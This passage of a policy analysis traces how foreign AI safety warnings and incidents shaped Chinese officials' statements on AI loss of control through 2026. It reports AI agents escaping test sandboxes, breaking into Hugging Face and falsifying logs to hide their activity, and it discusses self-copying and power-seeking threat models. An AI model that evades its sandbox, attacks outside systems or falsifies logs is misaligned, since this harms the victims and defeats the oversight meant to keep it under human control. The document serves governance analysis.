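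Two earlier documents strengthen Toner's point about the terms missing from the 2025 readout. The 2018 readout named deep learning, so study sessions don't always avoid technical words. China Brief (2025) notes that the 2017 national AI plan included theory for "general artificial intelligence" among its research aims, so the idea wasn't new to Chinese planners. The officials who drafted the 2025 readout must have known these terms and left them out. They may have wanted to avoid endorsing an American race for AGI, or may have thought that factories mattered more. Either way, an official who read the 2025 text would not learn that the most advanced models had dangers of their own.

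CnAISDA still had no staff or budget of its own six months after the session, which counts against Singer's inference about it.

### Who else called AI a public good?

Singer wrote that Xi's phrase about a public good was "directly borrowed" from texts such as the 2024 Venice statement by the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In economics, a public good is something everyone can use and nobody uses up, such as a lighthouse. The phrase is unusual enough in writing about AI to be worth tracing.

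In Chinese, Xi called AI a potential *guoji gonggong chanpin* (国际公共产品), which CSET translates as "international public good", while Xinhua's English service used "global" instead of "international". ChinaTalk argues that the difference matters because "global" treats the world as one community, while "international" allows China to make better deals with some countries than with others. But Chinese state media translate loosely, so the distinction is probably too fine to be conclusive.

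More importantly, Xi and the scientists applied the phrase to different things. In Venice the scientists called AI safety a global public good, because everyone benefits if nobody causes a catastrophe, and they wanted governments to pay for it. Xi said AI itself could be a global public good, in a paragraph about spreading its benefits to the Global South. If his staff did take the phrase from Venice, they left out the scientists' warning about catastrophe.

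Chinese diplomats had also used similar language before. On September 3, 2024, the same month as the Venice meeting, a reporter asked Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning about an AI seminar for developing countries in Shanghai. She answered that China would "continue to provide the world with such public goods" (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 3, 2024*, 2024). The state broadcaster CGTN reworded this as "global public goods" in *China pledges support for AI development and global cooperation* (2024).

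Mao Ning described China's AI training seminars as public goods, whereas Xi said seven months later that AI can be a public good. AI Safety in China calls the 2025 readout the first time the Chinese government described AI itself as a global public good, and searches have found no earlier instance. But the two claims are close, and a speechwriter could have moved from one to the other without any influence from Venice.

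The best argument for Singer's view again rests on Xue Lan, who signed the Venice statement and was the lead author of a report that called AI safety a global public good. Party staff had worked with him on three lectures. If one of them asked him for ideas in early 2025, the phrase could have reached Xi without outsiders seeing how. There is no public evidence that anyone did.

Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI* describes how provincial leaders publicly aligned themselves with Xi's message soon after the study session. Other officials later repeated the phrase he had used. It appeared in July 2025 in the opening sentence of Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The following May, a Chinese ambassador said that AI should become "an international public good that benefits all humankind", according to *Chinese envoy calls for promoting AI for greater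 good*. These later uses are evidence of Xi's authority, but they don't strengthen the case for Venice.

### How much a shared phrase proves

A match in wording like this one should change a reader's mind only a little, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that before looking at the wording, an analyst gives a 0.3 probability that foreign writing on AI safety influenced the 2025 readout. Suppose also that the phrase "public good" would appear with probability 0.8 if there was such influence and 0.5 if there was not. The second figure is fairly high because Chinese diplomats already liked the phrase. Seeing the phrase would then raise the analyst's probability of foreign influence from 0.3 to about 0.41.

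It may help to imagine 100 readouts. Foreign writing influenced 30 of them, and 24 of those contain the phrase. It did not influence the other 70, but 35 of those contain the phrase anyway. The analyst is therefore looking at one of 59 readouts with the phrase, and foreign writing influenced 24 of them:

0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.24 / 0.59 ≈ 0.41

The analyst's estimate has risen from 0.3 to about 0.41. The match counts for something, but influence is still less likely than not.

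The result depends most on how often the phrase would appear without any influence. If that probability were 0.05 instead of 0.5, the same calculation would give 0.24 / 0.275, or about 0.87. Gao Wen's 2021 paper and Nick Bostrom's book share four ways of selecting an AI's motives, a match that would be similarly unlikely without influence. "Public good" is far less distinctive. Looking for earlier Chinese uses of an idea is therefore a better way to tell whether a Chinese official borrowed it than collecting more resemblances to foreign texts.

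Counting the same phrase twice would also be a mistake. The July 2025 action plan should leave the estimate almost unchanged, because its drafters would have copied Xi's phrase regardless of where he got it. Treating the plan as a separate match with the same probabilities would wrongly raise the estimate again, to about 0.52.

Missing phrases can also be informative. With the original invented numbers, a readout without "public good" would have lowered the estimate from 0.3 to about 0.15. Toner's list of absent terms is useful for the same reason. If foreign writing about advanced AI had strongly influenced the speech, at least one of that writing's central terms would probably have appeared, unless Xi's staff had deliberately removed them.

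### Loss of control in the safety framework

Official technical guidance contains more distinctive language than the leaders' speeches. TC260, the standards committee under the CAC, published the first version of its AI safety framework in September 2024. The framework briefly discusses AI that people can no longer control, and says AI might one day acquire outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and compete with humans for control.

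Parts of this passage resemble the statement that Chinese and foreign scientists had signed in Beijing six months earlier. Both mention AI that copies itself and AI that seeks power. But the scientists also wanted to ban AI that deceives its makers, which the framework's passage leaves out, and the passage mentions self-awareness, which was not one of the scientists' red lines. Worries about conscious machines were familiar in China from science fiction and from scientists such as Zhang Bo. TC260's experts therefore probably did not copy the passage from the Beijing statement, though some may well have read it.

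The source of the framework's ideas is easier to trace than the route they took. Bostrom and other foreign writers had argued for years that a capable AI would try to gain resources and power whatever its final goal was, and Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen put much of Bostrom's book into Chinese in 2021. The framework's passage on self-copying and power-seeking is very unlikely to have come from thinking about Chinese chatbots. In the terms of the calculation above, the passage would be fairly unlikely without foreign influence, though that influence may have come entirely through Chinese texts.

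The framework also covered the misuse of AI in biology, which scientists abroad had been warning about for some time. In April 2025, AI Safety in China found little about the combination of AI and biology in other Chinese regulations and standards.

In the second version, from September 2025, TC260 discussed loss of control at greater length and made preventing it one of the framework's principles. It also added a category for risks that follow indirectly from the use of AI, alongside those inherent in the technology. The first version already listed self-copying, so the Canadian engineer's finding would have fitted there. With the second version, officials could also cite a principle when asking companies to test for self-copying.

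Neither version is binding, so the drafters could include an extreme risk with little consequence for anyone. This may be why such detailed language appeared there much earlier than in a speech by Xi.

### Xi's speech in Shanghai

On 17 July 2026 Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with a speech that state media published in full in Chinese and English. His most substantial earlier remarks on AI had come from study sessions, and outsiders had seen only summaries of them.

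In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) asked how people should get along with "thinking machines". The second of his four main points was about risk, and in it he called for the same kinds of monitoring, warning and response systems as in 2025. He said these systems should "ensure that AI is always under human control". Near the end, he said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve their measures to prevent loss of control (*shikong*, 失控).

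In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German research institute on China, describes Xi's speech in Shanghai as his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. He had given a similar warning at a study session in January 2026, but about future technologies in general. His audience in Shanghai included both Chinese officials and foreign guests.

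Other Chinese officials had raised the idea of AI escaping human control before Xi did. The diplomat Zhang Jun spoke of risks beyond human control in 2023 and warned that AI could become a "runaway wild horse". TC260, a technical committee, used the idea in its 2024 framework. In Shanghai, Xi described AI as a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. The general secretary's use of the idea matters a great deal because Chinese officials repeat what the leader says. But by July 2026 his speechwriters could have found everything they needed on the subject in Chinese official documents.

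One sentence in Xi's speech sounds more cautious in English than in Chinese. In the English version, Xi says that China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development". In the Chinese text, *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话* (2026), he says that China always gives equal weight to development and *anquan* (safety and security), a standard party formula meaning that neither should override the other. A foreigner who read only the English could conclude that Xi had put safety first.

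Right after asking for human control in the paragraph on risk, Xi urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and placing one country's security above that of others. This complaint was presumably about American restrictions on selling chips to China. Two months later, Global Times responded similarly to Dario Amodei's essay, accepting the danger he described but rejecting his remedy.

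It is less clear what Xi thinks loss of control would look like. Arcesati doubts that China's leaders share foreign researchers' worry that an AI system could pursue goals its makers never intended. She notes that Xi distinguished between "inherent and secondary" risks, which may mean he is concerned about flaws in the models themselves. That distinction closely follows the categories in TC260's 2025 framework, so it may reflect his speechwriters' reading more than his own fears. Arcesati also mentions an essay, published the day before in the party's main theory journal, that took a broader view of human control and included keeping human judgement and power in a world full of AI. An official could support that idea without believing that an AI system might ever escape human control.

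Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, thinks China's own progress explains the change. While Chinese models lagged behind, officials could treat the dangers of the most powerful systems as somebody else's problem. That became harder once Chinese companies were close to the frontier, and a country that wants to lead global AI governance also has to show that it understands other people's concerns. She notes that a few days before, Xi had spent more time than usual on AI safety at a national science conference. Her explanation fits Singer and Sheehan's finding that Chinese leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong. It also suggests a modest role for foreign warnings, since officials may have known about them for years and started to use them only when they could apply to China's own models.

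Xi has endorsed one precise limit on AI directly to a foreign leader. When he met President Biden in November 2024, the two agreed that AI should not have control of nuclear weapons. Foreign involvement is clear in this case without comparing phrases. But the agreement covers a single use of AI, and Xi may have given up little if he had never intended to let a machine make that decision. His sentence about *shikong* covers far more. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expects it to lead to more testing before companies release their models and to stricter rules on what they may release. The CAC issued guidelines on AI agents in May, two months before the speech, so some of the officials who would have to write those rules were acting before Xi named the danger.

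## How officials responded to particular foreign warnings and incidents

If foreign warnings reach Chinese officials, some officials should react soon after a big one. This is one of the few tests outsiders can run, because the dates are public. But the results are easy to misread, and the best-known example, from 2016 and 2017, is weaker evidence than people usually think.

### AlphaGo and the 2017 plan

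In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, an ancient Chinese game. The White House published two reports on AI that October and a third in December. In July 2017 the State Council issued its national AI plan, which aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, Kai-Fu Lee called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment". The New York Times reported in 2017 that two professors who had advised the government on AI had made a similar comparison.

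The professors' account is more reliable because they had dealt with the officials. The 2016 match fits the dates better than AlphaGo's May 2017 win over China's best player, Ke Jie, which Kai-Fu Lee emphasized most. Officials could hardly have drafted a plan for much of the government in the two months after the Ke Jie match.

The Chinese government was already interested in AI before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. In July 2015, eight months before the match, the State Council made AI one of eleven priorities in its "Internet Plus" policy. In May 2016, five months before the first American reports, the NDRC, MOST, MIIT and the CAC issued a three-year plan for AI. AlphaGo and the reports probably persuaded senior leaders to take over and expand work that ministries had already begun.

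The 2017 plan shows that its drafters followed AI policy abroad. They opened it by observing that the main developed countries were treating AI as a major strategy for competitiveness and national security, and were hurrying out plans of their own. The American reports also discussed safety, ethics and jobs, and the Chinese plan has passages on all three, so the drafters may have drawn on those discussions too. But they presented the foreign plans as competition. In this case, the State Council mainly heard about a foreign achievement and a rival's strategy, neither of which was a warning.

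### Two events on 30 May 2023

The Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement on 30 May 2023. The same day, Xi chaired a meeting of the party's Central National Security Commission, and the readout included a call for better *anquan* governance of AI. Foreign media reported the two events within about a day of each other, so readers could easily have taken the meeting as a reply to the statement.

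The commission's meeting was almost certainly not a response to the foreign warning. The commission approved two documents that afternoon, on monitoring security risks and on security education, and its staff must have started work on them well before then. The meeting covered national security as a whole and mentioned AI only in a phrase that also covered networks and data. The Politburo had already said in April that China should value the development of AGI and guard against its risks.

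A coincidence of this kind was quite likely that spring. The Future of Life Institute's open letter is dated 22 March. News broke on 1 May that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to speak about the dangers of AI. OpenAI's chief executive testified to the US Senate on 16 May, and the company published proposals for governing superintelligence on 22 May. Counting only those four events and the extinction statement, 31 of the 70 days from 22 March to 30 May fell within a week after a prominent foreign warning, so a Chinese meeting on a random day in that period had a 44 per cent chance of looking like a response.

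One of the earlier warnings may have influenced the readout. For example, someone on the commission's staff could have read the March letter and suggested the phrase. The shared date is not evidence either way. A detail that officials could only have got from the foreign event, such as the name of a model, would be stronger evidence, and several Chinese texts from 2026 contain one.

### Alerts and guidelines on AI agents

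Austrian developer Peter Steinberger created OpenClaw, a free program that lets an AI model operate someone's computer, running commands and opening files without asking each time. It became very popular in early 2026, and within a couple of weeks, in early February, the industry ministry's vulnerability platform warned about it. The platform advised organisations to check whether their installations were open to the internet and to tighten access. CNCERT, the cybersecurity centre under the CAC, warned in March that the agent might, among other things, misread an instruction and delete emails or important data.

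Both bodies could issue these alerts without a leader's approval because warning the public about risky software is part of their routine work. Their staff didn't need to agree with any theory about AI, only to notice that people in China were running the program. CNCERT could have published the Canadian engineer's finding as another vulnerability if her model had copied itself by exploiting a flaw in software that Chinese companies use. An argument that future models would copy themselves would not have given CNCERT a flaw to tell anyone to fix.

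In May the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents. They told developers to get better at detecting improper behaviour by agents, intervening, blocking it and recovering from it, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. The agencies also said users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions, and listed "operational loss of control" as a security risk alongside data poisoning, algorithm manipulation and software flaws.

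"Operational" probably limits the meaning here to cases where an agent does something its user did not want and the user can't stop it in time. An expert commentary on the CAC's website goes much further, explaining that the regulator's 2025 safety framework was meant to guard against a loss of control that threatens human survival. Because the regulator uses the phrase for anything from a deleted inbox to human extinction, readers have to check which meaning applies in a given document.

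The guidelines came about three months after the first OpenClaw alert, whereas the deepfake rule took almost four years. That comparison makes the CAC look a little better than it should, because guidelines usually have less legal force than a regulation. But the guidelines show that the CAC had linked agents to loss of control before July, when the most serious foreign incident happened.

### The breach of Hugging Face

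In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an American company whose website hosts AI models. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August.

Six days after that report, Wang Lihong, a deputy director of the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, listed five AI risks for a state television reporter at a press conference in Beijing. Under the second, Wang said that several technology giants had recently disclosed incidents in which models went out of control during safety evaluations, with agents getting around their sandboxes (sealed-off test systems) and attacking real outside systems. Wang ended by calling for a high degree of vigilance against "extreme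 loss of control". 光明网's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) reproduces the remarks.

Wang Lihong named no company, but the description almost certainly refers to the Hugging Face breach, and the plural suggests that the briefing notes also covered incidents at other companies. This is better evidence than anything in the leaders' speeches because an official at the agency that writes China's AI rules described a foreign event, in recognisable detail, as a reason to worry about loss of control.

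It's still unclear how news of the breach reached the bureau. The breach was front-page news around the world, so the bureau's staff could have read about it on their phones, without a neican or a foreign expert. A deputy bureau director also can't approve a regulation, but may well help write one.

The fifth risk on the list was "technological hegemony". Wang Lihong accused some countries of fabricating test reports on large models to smear other countries' technology. In August, according to The Straits Times, Britain's AI Security Institute had found that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, could also get around a testing sandbox. Wang did not name the reports in the briefing, and there were other foreign tests of Chinese models that the accusation could have referred to. But if the British finding was among them, the CAC accepted evidence of loss of control from American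 companies about their own models while rejecting similar evidence from a foreign government about a Chinese model.

That would be a serious gap, because Chinese regulators can do much more about Moonshot's models than about OpenAI's. The Hugging Face story was also easier for Chinese officials to accept because Hugging Face said it had investigated the intrusion with GLM-5.2, an openly released Chinese model, after more restricted American models proved less useful. Somebody reporting the incident to a superior could present it as an American failure that a Chinese product helped to clear up.

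### Mythos and the minister of state security

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in the spring of 2026, is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Chinese state media were discussing it by mid-July, when the Shanghai broadcaster's programme *锚点｜AI没有暂停键，人类如何守住安全红线？* (看看新闻Knews, 2026) said its ability to uncover old vulnerabilities exceeded the industry's expectations. Wang Lihong mentioned that frontier models were getting better at finding flaws but did not name any.

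Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, did name the models in an article on building an AI *anquan* barrier, published on 13 September in *China Cyberspace*, a magazine that the CAC manages. He wrote that American companies' recent release of "Mythos" (*shenhua*, 神话) and "Cyber" (*saibo*, 赛博, meaning OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber) marked a new stage in which vulnerabilities are found on an industrial scale, attack and defence are fully automatic, and AI fights AI. HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* quotes this passage at length.

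Chen's April 2025 essay did not refer to any particular foreign text or product. The 2026 article shows that foreign technical news had reached the ministry and got into a text that its minister signed. His staff probably drafted it, as ministers' staff generally do, so the names in it may reflect their reading more than his. The ministry also tests AI for cyber vulnerabilities, so some of its own people had a professional reason to study Mythos closely.

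The six risks in the article, translated from the Chinese headings, show what he wanted officials to worry about.

| Chen's heading | What he describes |
|---|---|
| Systematic effects on political security | "Hostile forces" using deepfakes, AI-written posts and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up conflict |
| Disruptive escalation of cyberattack and defence | Cheaper, easier attacks on China's critical infrastructure |
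| Large-scale growth in spying and leaks | Foreign agencies gathering data with AI, and Chinese users feeding secrets into foreign products |
| Monopolies that worsen unequal development | Export controls, blacklists and closed models, in the name of "national security" |
| Structural shocks to social governance | Laws and ethical rules that lag behind the technology |
| Fundamental change in warfare | AI's move from a supporting role to a key one in the US–Israeli conflict with Iran |

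In five of Chen's six risks, the danger comes largely or wholly from people or countries using AI against others. The other, listed fifth, is slow regulation. None of the six is loss of control, and the word for it, *shikong*, does not appear in the passages that HK01 and Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* quote. Chen writes that hostile use threatens "political security, institutional security, ideological security", where *anquan* can only mean "security", not "safety". He worried about what an enemy could do with a model like Mythos, while an American safety researcher reading about it might worry about what such a model could do if nobody could stop it.

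Chen therefore wants party leadership, a platform for supervising AI security, regular guidance on risks for companies and government departments, faster research on chips and software, and more computing infrastructure. He does not propose slowing down. But he also calls for deeper research into where AI is heading and a scientific assessment of the potential risks of new technologies, which could help foreign warnings reach officials. A department that took this recommendation seriously would have to assign someone to read what foreign laboratories publish.

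Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, reads the article as a message to Chinese companies and foreign rivals, ahead of the US–China summit later that month, that China would not trade political security for an agreement on AI safety, according to World Journal's *中國國安部長警告：AI恐成為外國勢力 威脅共產黨統治*, which relays a New York Times report. The timing fits his reading, but stressing political security is an ordinary part of a security minister's job, and Chen was writing in a magazine for officials who manage the internet. Chen would probably have made the same point whether or not a summit was coming.

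### Replies to Amodei

The article appeared the day after Dario Amodei's essay urging the AI industry to slow down, so its timing raises the same problem as on 30 May 2023. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), a Bloomberg report, found no sign of coordination and notes that Chen did not mention the American calls for a slower pace. A minister's office is also unlikely to have written, cleared and published an article detailing six risks overnight. It would therefore be wrong to count the article as a response to Amodei based on the dates alone.

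The real replies were the Global Times commentary and the Foreign Ministry's remark about "threat narratives". The newspaper acknowledged the danger but called Amodei's plan to contain China an "unrealistic delusion". The ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, did not discuss the danger. According to Mint, he was asked whether China's AI industry threatened the United States.

The two replies differ partly because Guo and Global Times have different jobs. Guo, a spokesman, was answering a question about China as a threat, so he had no need to discuss whether Amodei was right about the technology. Global Times was publishing a full commentary and had room for a concession. Neither reply is good evidence of what regulators thought. Chinese standards already allow developers to commission outside safety assessments, which is a weak version of Amodei's proposal to let independent evaluators work inside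 AI companies. An official at TC260 could have read that part of the essay with interest and said nothing about it in public.

This outcome was likely because Amodei had tied his warning to chip restrictions. Any Chinese official who publicly endorsed his call to slow down would have seemed to endorse the restrictions too.

### Do cyber threats travel faster?

The table lists the first public response that can be linked to each event, which may have come long after the first official heard about it.

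| Foreign event | First known Chinese response | Delay | Who responded | In what terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, March 2016 | Three-year AI plan, already part of an earlier policy | 2 months | Four ministries and agencies | Industrial growth |
| White House AI reports, October–December 2016 | National AI plan, July 2017 | 7–9 months | State Council | Competition, with some passages on safety |
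| Extinction statement, 30 May 2023 | None; the security meeting that day was a coincidence | – | – | – |
| OpenClaw becomes popular, early 2026 | Industry ministry alert, February | About 2 weeks | Vulnerability platform | Unsafe settings and exposed systems |
| Claude Mythos Preview, spring 2026 | Article naming the model, 13 September | Several months | Minister of state security | Hostile cyberattack |
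| Hugging Face breach, disclosed 16 July 2026 | CAC press conference, 1 September | Just under 7 weeks | Deputy bureau director | Extreme loss of control |
| Amodei's essay, 12 September 2026 | Global Times commentary | 1 day | Party newspaper | Real danger, hostile remedy |

The fastest reply was a rebuttal to Amodei, a kind of reply that needs almost no expertise or approval. The OpenClaw alert was the fastest response that gave instructions. Mythos was also a cyber threat, but several months passed before a minister named it in an article, so the table doesn't show that cyber news always gets a faster response. The rank of the responder matters at least as much as the subject, because alerts are routine work for a technical office, unlike a minister's article. The ministry may also have been working on Mythos privately from the first week.

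Warnings about cyber threats have a clearer advantage at the last step, when an official has to decide what to do. China has police, vulnerability databases and a state security ministry whose staff already know how to respond to a new kind of attack. Nobody has a comparable routine for handling a research paper's warning that a future AI system might deceive its makers.

The Hugging Face case is the most informative because it involved both loss of control and a cyberattack. Researchers had warned for years that an AI system might get out of a test and act against outsiders. OpenAI's agents then did so in a computer intrusion with a specific victim, a date and falsified logs, and Wang Lihong placed it under a heading that began with vulnerabilities and cyberattacks. Officials seem to respond sooner to a warning about loss of control when it takes the form of a security incident. Seven hand-picked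 events are too few to prove this, and the claim would be easier to believe if a purely cyber incident of similar fame had drawn an equally senior response in similar time.

### The government dialogue

In talks between governments, a foreign official can warn a Chinese leader of a danger with only an interpreter between them. The September trade talks between Scott Bessent and Politburo member He Lifeng included the first US-China dialogue on AI, according to a Commerce Ministry announcement in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

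Bessent said before the summit that they had discussed a formal way to communicate about risks, including uncontrolled behaviour by AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to the news site Arab48 (2026). This was about two months after the Hugging Face breach. It is probably the best evidence in these cases that a loss-of-control problem came up in front of a Chinese leader with real authority. It isn't clear from Bessent's account which side raised it. He Lifeng's staff might have put it on the agenda, since the CAC had spoken about the same incidents three weeks earlier.

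Within days, during Xi's state visit, which ended on 25 September, the two governments agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" wherever the State Council wrote "AI". Trump prefers that name for all artificial intelligence, so the wording does not show that the presidents discussed machines more intelligent than people. According to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the next round would be in November.

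Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, then published an unusually specific agenda in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It cited a person involved in the Chinese negotiations, who said that time had been very short in September and that the two countries would take up concrete questions in November. The account proposed that they first agree on what counts as a major risk and what model behaviour counts as serious loss of control. They should then settle which incidents each must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if one side doesn't. It gave a model's escape as an example.

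The writers had prepared by talking to a former OpenAI engineer, core participants in Track II dialogues between the two countries, and Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who suggested that his state could act first while Washington was slow. Foreign views therefore reached an outlet that had a source on the negotiating team. The only evidence that the outlet passed these views on to the negotiators is that the source was willing to talk to it.

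American specialists had similar ideas about the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. He said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then need a shared threshold and technical staff. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected a higher threshold, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Agents that broke into a Chinese company's servers would set off an alert under Triolo's threshold, but might not under Chan's unless somebody got hurt or lost a lot of money.

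In a speech on 10 November, reported in ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent added two subjects. He expected the countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. The foreign scientists who began meeting Chinese colleagues in 2023 had long proposed both. But Chinese official texts already had plenty of their own language about human control, and the trade negotiators may never have seen the scientists' statements.

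Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told the American broadcaster CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would go well beyond the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of the agreement in any written statement from the talks. Xinhua's version, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), includes only Xi's general remark about human control and does not mention the military. Bessent may have reported something Xi said privately, or may have turned a general sentence into a specific promise. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council think tank told VOA that China's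 armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions, so an unwritten promise of "involvement" would leave commanders a lot of discretion.

UDN reported that the two sides had confirmed 27 November for the next AI dialogue and were preparing it through the trade talks. On 24 November the legal scholar Gilad Abiri wrote about the upcoming dialogue in a Chinese-language commentary for the magazine Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026). He argued that the next question should be what developers must do before they release a system. Searches to early December have found no report that the meeting took place, and no account of what was discussed or who represented China.

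It may have happened quietly, or been delayed by other disputes. Washington had new restrictions on AI chips, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just resigned over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Other contacts continued. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) lists a two-day meeting of defence officials in Washington on crisis communications at the start of November, and talks in Shanghai later that month on avoiding accidents at sea. Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time that year at the G20 summit in Miami in December.
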